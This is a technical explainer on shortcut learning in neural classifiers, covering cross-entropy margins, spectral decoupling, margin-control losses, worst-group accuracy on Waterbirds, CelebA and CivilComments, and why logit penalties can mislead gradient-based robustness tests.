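# Logit and margin penalties against shortcut learning: how spectral decoupling and margin control work, and whether they remove reliance on spurious features

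## Shortcut features, logits and margins

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning classifier to base its predictions on a feature that goes with the label in the training data but not in every setting where the classifier is later used. Such a classifier scores well on data that resemble its training set, but it can do worse than random guessing when the feature no longer goes with the label. Logit and margin penalties change only the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes, by adding a term that penalizes very large network outputs. They don't require annotations showing which training examples contain the shortcut. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) introduced one such penalty, called spectral decoupling (SD), and Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, later placed it in a wider family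 that they named margin control. Both papers report better accuracy on data where the shortcut fails, but this does not by itself show that the networks have stopped using the shortcut.

Suppose a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs, and most waterbirds in the training set appear against water and most landbirds against land. The bird's body is the core feature, because its relation to the label holds in any location. The background is the shortcut feature, because it predicts the label in the training set but suggests the wrong one for a duck in a forest. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced such a dataset, Waterbirds, made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds.

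Puli and colleagues point out that the bird's body completely determines the label. The background therefore adds no information, and a network that ignored it could still bring its training loss to zero. Something other than the information in the data must favour the shortcut, and the loss function may be one cause.

### Cross-entropy and the margin

Standard training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the network's parameters to minimise the average loss over the training examples. Every photograph has the same weight in that average, so a rare kind of photograph hardly affects it.

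Write the label as *y* = +1 for a waterbird and *y* = −1 for a landbird. For an image *x* the network returns a single real number *f*(*x*), the logit. A positive logit means "waterbird", and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)) turns the logit into a probability that the bird is a waterbird. The margin is the label times the logit, *m* = *y f*(*x*). It is positive when the network is right, and it grows as the network becomes more confident in the right answer. For two classes the cross-entropy loss (or log-loss) depends on the margin alone:

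ℓ(*m*) = log(1 + e^(−*m*))

| Margin | Probability given to the correct label | Loss | Size of the loss's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.0486 | 0.0474 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

At a margin of 1 the network already classifies the example correctly, but raising the margin to 3 cuts the loss by more than five-sixths, and raising it from 3 to 6 divides the loss by about twenty. The loss never reaches zero, so a larger margin always lowers cross-entropy. The slope of the loss determines how strongly an example influences the parameters during training, and this influence is about a hundred times weaker at margin 6 than at margin 1. If the network has reached large margins on most bird images using the background alone, those images provide little further signal for learning the shape of a beak. *Gradient Starvation* analyses this effect under that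 name.

### Where gradient descent ends up

In a linear classifier, the logit is a weighted sum *w*·*x* of the input features. If the training data are separable, meaning that some choice of weights gives every example a positive margin, then doubling those weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss. No finite set of weights is therefore best, and under gradient descent the weights grow without limit. The predicted class depends only on the direction of the weights, not on their overall size.

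Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to that of the max-margin solution, the weight vector that solves

minimise ‖*w*‖² subject to *y*ₙ *w*·*x*ₙ ≥ 1 for every training example *n*.

The result is called an implicit bias because the loss has no term for the norm of the weights or the constraint. The bias arises because, as all margins grow, each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks roughly as e^(−*m*), as the slope column above shows. The examples with the smallest margins therefore soon provide nearly all of the gradient. The weights become a positive combination of those few examples, which is the property that characterises the max-margin solution.

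The loss falls as 1/*t* after *t* steps, but for almost all datasets the gap between the weights' current direction and the max-margin direction shrinks much more slowly, as 1/log *t*. A classifier can therefore keep changing which features it weighs most long after it has stopped making training errors.

The theorem covers linear classifiers and extends to deep networks only in a restricted setting where a single layer trains. Soudry and colleagues warn that adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each parameter, change the bias toward the max-margin solution, but Puli and colleagues cite later proofs that Adam has a similar bias. Weight decay, the usual penalty on the squared size of the weights, also moves the solution away from the exact max-margin one unless the penalty is vanishingly small. The networks in margin-control experiments train with Adam, weight decay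 and a finite number of passes through the data, so their training is better understood as moving toward the max-margin solution than as reaching it.

The constraint requires only that each margin be at least 1, whether the margin comes from the bird or from the lake behind it. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution can depend more on the shortcut than on the core feature.

### Speed of learning, and two meanings of "spectral"

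*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) showed that a matrix, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), governs how a network's outputs change during training. Its entry for two images is the inner product of two gradients, each the gradient of the logit on one image with respect to all the parameters. A large entry means that a training step on one image also shifts the logit on the other. The eigenvectors of the matrix are patterns of output over the training set, such as "positive on water backgrounds, negative on land backgrounds", and each eigenvalue sets how fast training fits its pattern, so the network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues sooner. In the limit of very wide networks, the kernel stays constant during training, and with a squared-error loss the remaining error along a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is training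 time. If the background pattern had ten times the eigenvalue of the body pattern, training would have removed only about 37% of the error along the body pattern by the time it had removed 99% along the background pattern. The tenfold ratio is hypothetical, but there is some evidence for the ordering. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) mapped which image regions matter to each component of a small convolutional network and found that on Waterbirds the components with large eigenvalues focus on the background.

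Spectral decoupling (SD) gets its name from this sort of analysis. *Gradient Starvation* decomposes the network's gradients into singular values (their squares are the eigenvalues of the NTK) and shows that, for an idealised network, a penalty on the logits makes those values cancel out of the training equations. Using the method does not require computing a spectrum. SD takes the cross-entropy loss, drops the general weight-decay term, and adds (λ/2)‖*ŷ*‖², where *ŷ* is the list of logits on the training examples and λ is now the penalty's strength.

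Spectral norm regularisation has a similar name to SD, but it penalises the network's weight matrices rather than its outputs. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, penalise the largest singular value of each weight matrix, which is the greatest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector. They aimed to stop small changes in the input from causing large changes in the output, and they tested the method on ordinary image classification rather than on shortcuts.

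### Groups, worst-group accuracy and three datasets

To see whether a shortcut does harm, researchers split the data into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut value. The Waterbirds dataset has two majority groups, waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, in which the background matches the label as it does in most of the training data. Its two minority groups are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any group. A failure on that group can barely lower average accuracy, because the group may contain only one example in a hundred.

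Three datasets recur in this literature.

Waterbirds has 4,795 training images. Sagawa and colleagues placed 95% of the birds in each class on the matching background, which left 56 waterbirds on land as the smallest group. They split each class evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test images, so that there would be enough of the rare combinations to measure performance on them.

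**CelebA** consists of photographs of celebrities, labelled by hair colour as blond or dark, and the shortcut is gender. Of 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. The correlation was already present in the photographs, and researchers cannot produce more images of the rare group at will, as they can with Waterbirds.

**CivilComments** holds 450,000 comments on online articles, 269,038 of them for training. The label is whether a majority of at least ten crowdworkers found the comment toxic, and the shortcut is a mention of a demographic identity. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for data that shift between training and use, tracks eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White), which combine with the two labels to make 16 groups. The groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities, and a comment that mentions none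 belongs to no group. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) uses a coarser version with four groups, based on the label and whether the comment mentions any of the identities. Worst-group figures from the two versions are not comparable.

The results of plain ERM training below come from Sagawa and colleagues for the two image datasets and from *WILDS* for the comments.

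| Dataset | Label | Shortcut | Groups | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | blond or dark hair | gender | 4 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| CivilComments | toxic or not | mention of an identity | 16 | 92.2% | 56.0% |

On the training images, however, the Waterbirds and CelebA networks classified at least 99.9% of every group correctly, including the rarest. The Waterbirds network had thus fitted all 56 waterbirds on land without learning a rule that worked on new ones. A network can do this by using the background for most images and memorising incidental details of the exceptions.

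### What "removing reliance" can mean

When a paper reports that a method mitigates shortcut learning or removes reliance on a shortcut, the claim may be that worst-group accuracy rises. It may be that the prediction no longer changes when only the shortcut changes. Or it may be that nobody can any longer read the shortcut from the network's internal features. These claims can come apart, and a very small classifier is enough to see how. Let its logit be

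*f* = *a* × body + *b* × background,

where body is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and background is +1 for water and −1 for land. The margin is *a* + *b* in the majority groups and *a* − *b* in the minority groups.

With *a* = 2 and *b* = 4 those margins are 6 and −2, so the classifier gets every minority example wrong. If a training method swaps the weights, so that *a* = 4 and *b* = 2, the margins become 6 and 2, and worst-group accuracy rises from 0 to 100%. But the classifier still uses the background, and moving a waterbird from a lake to a wood lowers its logit from 6 to 2. On a clear photograph the predicted class stays the same. On a blurred one, where the body signal is only 0.4 instead of 1, the logit is 3.6 over water and −0.4 over land, so the predicted class changes with the background. A test of invariance should therefore compare logits as well as predicted classes,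 using pairs of inputs that differ only in the shortcut. Such pairs are easy to make when the backgrounds are pasted in, but much harder to make when the shortcut is gender in a photograph of a face.

Many papers nevertheless treat worst-group accuracy as a gauge of reliance, though it may also reflect label imbalance and the difficulty of some groups. Puli and colleagues write that the more a model depends on the shortcut, the worse its worst-group error. *WILDS* takes high worst-group accuracy, relative to the average, to imply that the model makes no spurious association between identity and toxicity. In the benchmark's CivilComments dataset, toxic comments are a minority. When the researchers sampled toxic and non-toxic comments equally often, without using the identity annotations, worst-group accuracy rose from 56.0% to 69.2%. Their best method that did use identity annotations reached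 70.0%, so most of the gain came from correcting the label imbalance. We cannot tell from the accuracy whether the rebalanced classifier also gave less weight to mentions of identity. *WILDS* also acknowledges that part of the gap between groups may arise because some groups are harder to classify, for instance because annotators disagree more often about comments that mention certain identities. A classifier that ignored identity could therefore still do poorly on its worst group.

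The claim about internal features is stricter than invariance. Internal features here are the numbers in the network's last hidden layer, from which the final layer computes the logit. If *b* = 0 in the small classifier, the output no longer responds to the background, but the features still contain it. Researchers usually check for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the shortcut from the features. The probe needs data in which label and shortcut are unrelated, because on the Waterbirds training set it could guess the background correctly 95% of the time from the bird alone. Some methods act on the features directly. Correct-n-Contrast, one of the methods Puli and colleagues compare with margin control, trains the network towards similar features for examples that share a label but appear to differ in the shortcut. A penalty on the logits does not directly constrain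 the features, so a network can satisfy it while its last hidden layer still encodes the background.

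## Spectral decoupling: a penalty on the logits

Spectral decoupling penalizes the squared logits, so once an example's margin is large enough, extra confidence increases the penalty more than it reduces the rest of the loss. *Gradient Starvation* derives the penalty from an analysis of how features compete during training. Under ordinary weight decay, a strong feature can hold back a weaker one because training examples share features and so affect one another's margins. The logit penalty removes this dependence between examples from the equations that describe the end of training.

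### Features of a linearised network

The logits of a deep network depend on its parameters in a complicated way. In the limit of very wide networks, where the NTK stays constant, a linear formula is accurate:

*ŷ* = Φθ

Here *ŷ* is the vector of logits on the *n* training examples and θ is the vector of parameters, both measured relative to their values at the start of training. The matrix Φ has one row per example, containing the gradient of that example's logit with respect to the parameters.

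Multiplying each row of Φ by the example's label, +1 or −1, gives the label-signed matrix *Y*Φ, and *Y*Φθ is then the list of margins. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into three factors:

*Y*Φ = *U S V*ᵀ

Each row of *V*ᵀ is a direction in parameter space, and "feature" has this technical meaning in the derivation. The diagonal matrix *S* holds the strength *s*ⱼ of each feature. The entry *u*ᵢⱼ of *U* is the weight of feature *j* in example *i*, and it is positive where the feature supports the correct label. The network's response to feature *j* is a weighted sum of the margins:

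*z*ⱼ = Σᵢ *u*ᵢⱼ *m*ᵢ

Each of these features is a singular direction that in general mixes the bird's body and the background, though it may lean heavily towards the background. The columns of *U* are orthogonal, so the label-signed patterns of the body and the background cannot both be columns on Waterbirds. The body's pattern is +1 for every image, and the background's is +1 for 95% of the images and −1 for the rest, so the two overlap far too much to be orthogonal.

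Gradient starvation now has an exact definition. Feature *i* starves feature *j* if

d*z*ⱼ\* / d(*s*ᵢ²) < 0,

where the star marks the value at the end of training. In other words, making feature *i* stronger leaves the network with a weaker response to feature *j*, although feature *j* itself has not changed.

### Why weight decay lets one feature starve another

The derivation starts from cross-entropy with weight decay, Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−*m*ᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖θ‖². Cross-entropy is a convex curve, so at every point it equals the highest of its tangent lines:

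log(1 + e^(−*m*)) = max over α of [*H*(α) − α*m*], with *H*(α) = −α log α − (1 − α) log(1 − α)

The maximum is at α = 1/(1 + e^*m*), the size of the loss's slope at margin *m*. Each training example therefore has its own α, which measures the example's remaining influence on the parameters.

With the α's held fixed, the loss is linear in θ apart from the weight-decay term, so the best θ has a simple formula, θ = (1/λ)Φᵀ*Y*α. Substituting it into *Y*Φθ gives the margins:

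*m* = (1/λ) *U S*² *U*ᵀ α

The matrix *U S*² *U*ᵀ is the NTK with its signs adjusted for the labels. Unless it happens to be diagonal, each example's margin depends on the α's of other examples as well as on its own. One image of a landbird on land thus gains margin from all the other landbirds on land. *Gradient Starvation* treats the α's as quantities that change over time,

dα/dt = η [log((1 − α)/α) − (1/λ) *U S*² *U*ᵀ α],

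where η is the learning rate, and proves that every resting point of this system attracts nearby values. This description in terms of examples is the dual of the usual one in terms of parameters.

The coupled equations have no general closed-form solution, so the proof of starvation (Theorem 2 in the paper) starts from a case that can be solved, in which each feature occurs in a single example and *U* is the identity matrix. The proof then uses a small rotation of *U*, by an amount δ, to give each of two examples a little of the other's feature, and calculates the effect to first order in δ. If feature 1 is stronger, the derivative of *z*₂\* with respect to *s*₁² is negative and proportional to δ, so there is no starvation where the examples share no features.

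A small simulation in the paper shows the effect with more overlap than the theorem allows. Example 1 has weights of 0.8 and −0.6 on the two features, and example 2 has weights of 0.6 and 0.8. The strength of feature 2 stays at 2 while that of feature 1 rises from 2 to 6. With λ = 1, the equations above have the following solutions.

| Strength of feature 1 | Margin of example 1 | Margin of example 2 | Response to feature 1 | Response to feature 2 | Ratio of responses |
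|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.46 | 0.21 | 7 |
| 4 | 2.09 | 1.81 | 2.76 | 0.19 | 15 |
| 6 | 2.80 | 2.30 | 3.62 | 0.16 | 23 |

Tripling the strength of feature 1 cuts the response to feature 2 by about a quarter. Example 2 contains both features, and a stronger feature 1 raises that example's margin without any contribution from feature 2. The example's α falls from 0.26 to 0.09, so it provides much less signal for learning feature 2.

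### Replacing weight decay with a penalty on the logits

The coupling comes from the factor *S*² between *U* and *U*ᵀ, and a different penalty can cancel it. SD replaces ‖θ‖² with ‖*ŷ*‖², which in the linearised network equals ‖*S V*ᵀθ‖². This penalises movement along each feature in proportion to the square of its strength, so it restrains strong features more than weak ones. The best θ for fixed α's becomes (1/λ)*V S*⁻² *V*ᵀ Φᵀ*Y*α, and the margins are then

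*m* = (1/λ) *U S*² *S*⁻² *U*ᵀ α = α/λ.

The dual equation changes accordingly:

dα/dt = η [log((1 − α)/α) − α/λ]

Each example's equation now contains only its own α. Strengthening one feature no longer affects the solution through the other examples.

The last step requires *U U*ᵀ to be the identity matrix. This holds if Φ has full row rank, meaning that no example's gradient is a linear combination of the others'. The network could then give the training examples any set of logits. The paper uses this condition without stating it. The condition is plausible for a network with many more parameters than training images but cannot hold for a model with fewer parameters than examples.

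The word "decoupling" also promises more than the equations deliver about the course of training. In practice gradient descent updates the parameters, not the α's. In the linearised network the margins then change as

d*m*/dt = η *U S*² *U*ᵀ (α − λ*m*),

and the coupling matrix is still there. Strong features still move first, and examples still affect one another along the way. *Gradient Starvation* acknowledges that the dual equations and actual training need not follow the same path and relies only on their reaching the same end point. SD therefore changes where training would end if it ran long enough, but a network that stops early may not have reached that point.

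### Every example ends at the same margin

At the resting point α = λ*m*, and α is also 1/(1 + e^*m*). With full row rank, every training example therefore ends at the same margin, the solution of

λ*m* = 1/(1 + e^*m*).

The same equation follows from the loss on a single example, log(1 + e^(−*m*)) + (λ/2)*m*². As the margin *m* grows, the cross-entropy term falls and the penalty rises, and their slopes cancel at exactly one value of *m*.

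| Penalty strength λ | Final margin | Probability given to the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The gradient from an example increases its margin when the margin is below its final value and reduces it when the margin is above. Suppose λ is 0.01, which gives a final margin of 3.36, and the background alone has brought most waterbirds on water to a margin of 6. Under plain cross-entropy, the gradients from those images would still slightly increase the weight on the background. Under SD they reduce it, while the gradients from waterbirds on land, whose margins are still below 3.36, increase the weight on features that would raise those margins. *Gradient Starvation* gives a similar intuition. A network can lower its loss on an example by becoming more confident in a feature it has already learned or by learning a new one, and SD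 discourages the first option because it also inflates the logits of examples that the network already classifies well.

In the two-example simulation, equal margins keep the responses to the two features in the ratio 7 to 1, whatever the strength of feature 1. More generally, if every margin is *m*, the response to feature *j* is *m* Σᵢ *u*ᵢⱼ. This response no longer depends on the feature's strength *s*ⱼ, but it still depends on how consistently the feature supports the correct label across the training set. SD thus removes the advantage a shortcut has from being strong, but not the advantage it has from agreeing with the label on nearly all training images.

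The equations also do not determine which input features the classifier will use. Each decoupled variable α corresponds to a training example, not to a feature such as body or background. Equal margins therefore fix only the combined contribution of the features in each training image. A waterbird on land can reach the final margin because the network recognises its body or has memorised that particular photograph, which can also happen under plain cross-entropy. Full row rank, the condition for exact decoupling, also makes this memorisation possible.

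### The algorithm and its variants

One training step of SD looks like this:

1. Compute the logits for a batch of examples.
2. Compute the cross-entropy loss from the logits and the labels.
3. Add λ/2 times the sum of the squared logits, or their mean if the cross-entropy is also a mean.
4. Update the parameters by gradient descent on the total, without general weight decay.

The penalty requires no second network and adds negligible computation. For more than two classes, the derivation repeats the same steps with a separate set of α's for each class.

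Papers define and apply the penalty differently, which affects how to read a reported λ. Puli and colleagues write the penalty as λ*f*(*x*)² without the factor of one half, so a λ of 0.01 in their notation is as strong as 0.02 in the original. They also tune weight decay alongside SD instead of dropping it. In the Colored MNIST experiment, where digits have misleading colours, *Gradient Starvation* applies the penalty only after 450 training steps.

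A more substantial variant replaces the penalty with (λ/2)‖*ŷ* − γ‖², which pulls the logits towards a target γ instead of zero. The examples remain decoupled because γ only shifts each example's own equation. For CelebA, the researchers set λ and γ separately for each class because one class had 5.65 times as many examples as the other. Their search gave λ = 0.088 and γ = 0.44 for the common class, and λ = 0.012 and γ = 2.5 for the rare one.

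These settings give the two classes different margins. If the rare class, blond hair, has the label +1, balancing the slopes as before gives a final logit of about 4.0 for blond and about −1.55 for dark hair. A face halfway between them would get a logit of about 1.2, and the classifier would label it blond. The variant therefore also corrects for class imbalance, which can raise accuracy on blond men even if the network relies on gender as much as before.

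Squared-error loss would also limit margins, because it penalises any departure from a preset target. *Gradient Starvation* argues that the main drawback of this loss is having to choose the target, since some photographs show a cat more clearly than others. Plain SD requires choosing only λ, but λ then sets the same margin for clear and unclear photographs. The variant with γ requires choosing a target again.

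### Assumptions and an objection

Theorem 2 covers only a network in the NTK regime, trained on a two-class task with two features that barely overlap. It also assumes that weight decay is weak compared with the strengths of the features, and it simplifies the dual equation in a way that is accurate only when the α's are small. The paper's experiments use ordinary networks outside the NTK regime, so they can show that the method works there but not that it works for the reason the theorem gives.

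Puli and colleagues object that the theory does not cover even a simple linear task on which SD succeeds. Each input has a shortcut equal to +10 or −10, a core feature equal to the label, and 298 coordinates of random noise. The shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples and 10% of the test examples. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples with plain cross-entropy classifies less than 40% of the test examples correctly, while the same model trained with SD classifies 100% correctly.

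The objection is to Lemma 1, the approximation that Theorem 2 depends on. If *U* is close to the identity matrix, each feature belongs almost entirely to one example, and the gradients of any two examples must be nearly orthogonal. For a linear model, those gradients are the inputs. Two inputs with the same label and shortcut value have an inner product far from zero, because the shortcut contributes 100 and the core feature contributes 1, plus a noise term that is positive about half the time.

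The objection undermines only the account of starvation, because the cancellation of *S*² in the SD equation does not use Lemma 1. But the cancellation fails on the linear task for another reason. With 1,000 examples and 300 input coordinates, the rows of Φ cannot be linearly independent, so some coupling between the examples remains. SD still works because the core feature alone can give every example the same margin. At the right size, that margin minimises the penalised loss on each example, so no other classifier can have a lower total. Equal margins, rather than decoupling, therefore explain the result, and Puli and colleagues base their own family of losses on them.

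### Two moons and CIFAR

The first experiments with SD measured the input-space margin, the distance from an example to the decision boundary. They involved no shortcut that fails at test time.

In the two-moons task, the points of two classes form interlocking crescents. When the crescents overlap too much for a straight line to separate them, a two-layer network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary. If the points are shifted slightly so that a straight line can separate the classes with a small gap, the network learns an almost straight boundary that runs very close to some of the points. It uses the horizontal coordinate and largely ignores the vertical one. Weight decay, dropout (which switches off random units during training), batch normalisation (which rescales the activity of each layer), the Adam optimiser and longer training all leave the boundary much the same. SD produces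 a curved boundary with more room on both sides.

This matches the theory well, since the network now uses a feature that it would otherwise neglect. However, both coordinates in this task are legitimate, so the network should use both. When one of two predictive features is a shortcut, the network should use only the other, and the experiment does not test whether SD can achieve that. *Gradient Starvation* suggests that starving weaker features even protects a network against overfitting when the test data share the dominant feature, and that whether SD helps depends on the task and the test distribution.

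The researchers used images from CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), the hundred-class CIFAR-100, and a cats-and-dogs subset of CIFAR-10. Nobody can calculate the distance to a deep network's decision boundary exactly, so they estimated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack changes the pixels in many small steps, each in the direction that most increases the loss, while keeping the total change below a limit. They trained a four-layer convolutional network ten times with and without SD.

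| Dataset | Training | Accuracy on original test images | Accuracy on perturbed test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | cross-entropy | 92.8% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SD, λ = 0.01 | 92.9% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | cross-entropy | 69.2% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | SD, λ = 0.05 | 70.5% | 24.9% |

Accuracy under attack more than doubled on CIFAR-10, and accuracy on the original images did not fall. The researchers chose λ by the average of accuracy on original and perturbed images. This somewhat favours SD in the comparison, because they tuned it on the same kind of attack they tested it with. Larger values of λ lowered accuracy on the original images.

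### Logit squeezing and misleading attack results

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) had already used a similar penalty to defend against such attacks. They suspected that overconfidence made networks easier to fool, so they penalised the norm of the logits, a method they called logit squeezing. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, a network trained with the penalty and with random noise added to its inputs classified 86.4% of the attacked images correctly, compared with about 25% for noise alone. Adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data and requires far more computation, reached 93.2%.

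A penalty on the logits widens the input-space margin, the distance between an image and the decision boundary, only if it shrinks the gradients proportionally more than the logits. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019) estimates this distance as a ratio, which for two classes amounts to the size of the logit divided by the size of its gradient with respect to the pixels. Halving every logit also halves every gradient, so the boundary stays where it was. In the paper's experiments, simple penalties of this kind could reduce robustness when used alone and became effective only when combined with noise during training.

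The attack may also fail even though a damaging perturbation exists. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, and it can get stuck if the loss around an image has many small peaks. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found such peaks in networks trained with logit squeezing. Their MNIST network kept 70.6% accuracy under a standard PGD attack, but only 5.0% when they used more and larger steps and restarted the attack from thousands of random points. The stronger attack lowered an adversarially trained network's accuracy only from 95.2% to 88.0%. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the accuracy of a network trained with logit squeezing from 27.0% to 1.7%.

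Mosbach and colleagues conclude that logit squeezing gives no actual robustness, but *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) notes that the penalty still helps a little against attacks that do not use gradients. At least part of the apparent robustness, and perhaps nearly all of it, came from making the attack's gradients less useful.

This is a reason for caution about SD's result on CIFAR-10, which also depends on a PGD attack. The same collapse may not occur with SD, because the networks in the logit-squeezing tests had different architectures and were trained on noisy images. But the rise from 30.1% to 67.7% shows only that one attack succeeded less often, and the true input-space margin may have grown by much less. Even a real gain in margin would not show whether SD reduces reliance on shortcuts, because moving a bird from a lake to a forest changes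 the image far more than these attacks are allowed to.

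## Margin control: losses that favour equal margins

A margin-control loss falls as an example's margin grows towards a threshold and rises once the margin passes it. Puli and colleagues arrived at these losses by studying a linear task where SD works, even though the theory of gradient starvation doesn't cover it. The core feature alone can bring the training loss to zero in this task, yet plain cross-entropy produces a classifier that depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature. They attribute this to cross-entropy training moving towards the max-margin solution, and prove that a classifier with equal margins on all the training examples cannot use the shortcut in this task.

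### The linear task

Each example has *d* input coordinates:

*x* = [*B z*, *y*, δ]

The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The shortcut *z* equals *y* with probability ρ and −*y* otherwise. The constant *B* > 1 scales up the shortcut and therefore the gradient for its weight, so training picks up the shortcut early, as it often does in real networks. The core feature is the label itself, without noise. The other *d* − 2 coordinates, δ, are independent standard normal draws and carry no information about the label.

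A linear classifier has a weight *w*ₛ for the shortcut, a weight *w*_c for the core feature and a vector of weights *w*ₑ for the noise. Its margins are

- majority group (*z* = *y*): *w*_c + *B w*ₛ + *y* *w*ₑ·δ
- minority group (*z* = −*y*): *w*_c − *B w*ₛ + *y* *w*ₑ·δ

Whether the classifier depends more on the shortcut or on the core feature comes down to whether *B w*ₛ is larger than *w*_c.

The simulation in which cross-entropy stayed below 40% test accuracy has *B* = 10, *d* = 300 and 1,000 training examples, with ρ = 0.9 in the training data and 0.1 in the test data. After 50,000 passes through the training data, the classifier gets every training example right, with a loss of about 10⁻⁹, so training has not stalled at a poor solution. It correctly classifies about 90% of new majority examples but only about 30% of new minority examples, which make up most of the test set.

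If *w*_c were larger than *B w*ₛ, accuracy would be at least 50% in both groups, because the noise in a new example is as likely to raise the margin as to lower it. The classifier must therefore depend more on the shortcut. It still fits the roughly 100 minority examples in the training set by using the noise coordinates. Each of those examples has its own random pattern in δ, and weights tuned to these patterns can outweigh the shortcut, but the patterns do not recur in new data.

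Weight decay is the usual remedy for this sort of overfitting. In an 800-dimensional version, Puli and colleagues found that a very weak penalty, with a coefficient of 10⁻⁸, raised test accuracy only to about 50%. Weaker penalties made little difference, and stronger ones gave worse results than no penalty. They suggest that tightly limiting the size of the weights favours the shortcut, because a small weight on a large input can produce a large logit.

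The failure also occurs in a small neural network. A network with one hidden layer of 200 units was trained on 3,000 examples with 100 dimensions. Its test accuracy stayed below 50% after 40,000 passes, although its training loss was under 10⁻¹⁰.

### Why the max-margin solution uses the shortcut

The max-margin solution has the smallest weight norm that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs *w*_c = 1, so its squared norm is 1. With *B* = 10, a shortcut weight of 0.1 adds 1 to every majority margin and only 0.01 to the squared norm. It also subtracts 1 from every minority margin, so a classifier that uses the shortcut needs something else to bring those margins back up to 1.

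Theorem 1 gives conditions under which noise does this cheaply enough. Suppose that *k* of the *n* training examples are in the minority group. There are constants *C*₁, *C*₂ and *N*₀ such that, for *n* > *N*₀, the max-margin solution has *B w*ₛ > *w*_c with probability at least 1 − 1/(3*n*), provided that

- *k* < *n*/10, so the minority group is small;
- *d* ≥ *C*₁ *k* log(3*n*), so there are many noise coordinates for each minority example;
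- *B* > *C*₂ √(*d*/*k*), so the shortcut is large enough.

The proof compares the cheapest classifier that depends more on the shortcut with the cheapest one that does not.

For the shortcut side, it is enough to construct one good candidate. This candidate gives the core feature no weight, and its *w*ₛ is chosen so that the shortcut contributes about +1 to majority margins and −1 to minority margins. Its noise weights are 2/*d* times the sum of the minority examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label. A noise vector has a squared length of about *d*, so every minority example gains about 2 from its own vector and ends with a margin near 1. A majority example has an unrelated noise vector, so its margin moves by a random amount of typical size 2√(*k*/*d*), which is small when *d* is much larger than *k*. The candidate's squared norm is about 4*k*/*d* + 1/*B*², and the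 condition on *B* keeps 1/*B*² below roughly 2*k*/*d*.

Now take any classifier with *w*_c ≥ *B w*ₛ, and average its margins over the *k* minority examples and 9*k* majority examples. The core feature and the shortcut together contribute at most 2*w*_c to this average. The noise contributes at most the length of *w*ₑ times √(*d*/10*k*), because averaging 10*k* random vectors shortens them. The average must be at least 1, so the squared norm cannot be below

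1 / (4 + *d*/(10*k*)),

which is close to 10*k*/*d* when *d* is much larger than *k*. Puli and colleagues reach the same bound through convex duality. The shortcut classifier therefore wins, at about 6*k*/*d* or less against about 10*k*/*d*. It needs noise only for the minority examples, whereas a classifier that avoids the shortcut must either pay for the core feature or use noise to raise the margins of the majority as well.

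The theorem implies that accuracy on new minority examples is at most 50%, however well the classifier fits the training set. The noise term for these examples is centred on zero, so the margin is centred on *w*_c − *B w*ₛ, which is negative.

A positive weight on the shortcut would not be enough for this. With 200 dimensions and 1,000 examples, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy still depended on the shortcut but reached 100% test accuracy, because the core feature outweighed the shortcut. The accuracy therefore did not reveal that the classifier was using both features.

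### Fewer parameters than examples

Many accounts of shortcut learning blame overparameterisation, meaning that the model has more parameters than training examples and can therefore memorise the exceptions. Corollary 1 shows that the failure does not require it. Let *d* = τ*n*, with τ between 0 and 1, so that the linear classifier has fewer weights than there are examples. If

*k* < *n* × min{1/10, τ/(*C*₁ log 3*n*)},

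the conditions on *n* and *B* still apply, and cross-entropy training again converges to a classifier with *B w*ₛ > *w*_c. Memorising only the minority group takes far fewer dimensions than memorising the whole training set.

The corollary is hard to apply in practice. The constants in the proof are about 5.6 million for *C*₁ and 0.69 for *C*₂. With 1,000 examples, 100 of them in the minority group, Theorem 1 would need about 4.5 billion dimensions, while the simulation has 300. For the corollary to apply with even one minority example, the training set would need more than 100 million examples. The candidate in the proof would also not be a good one at the size of the simulation, because 4*k*/*d* is about 1.33, more than the squared norm of 1 for the core feature alone.

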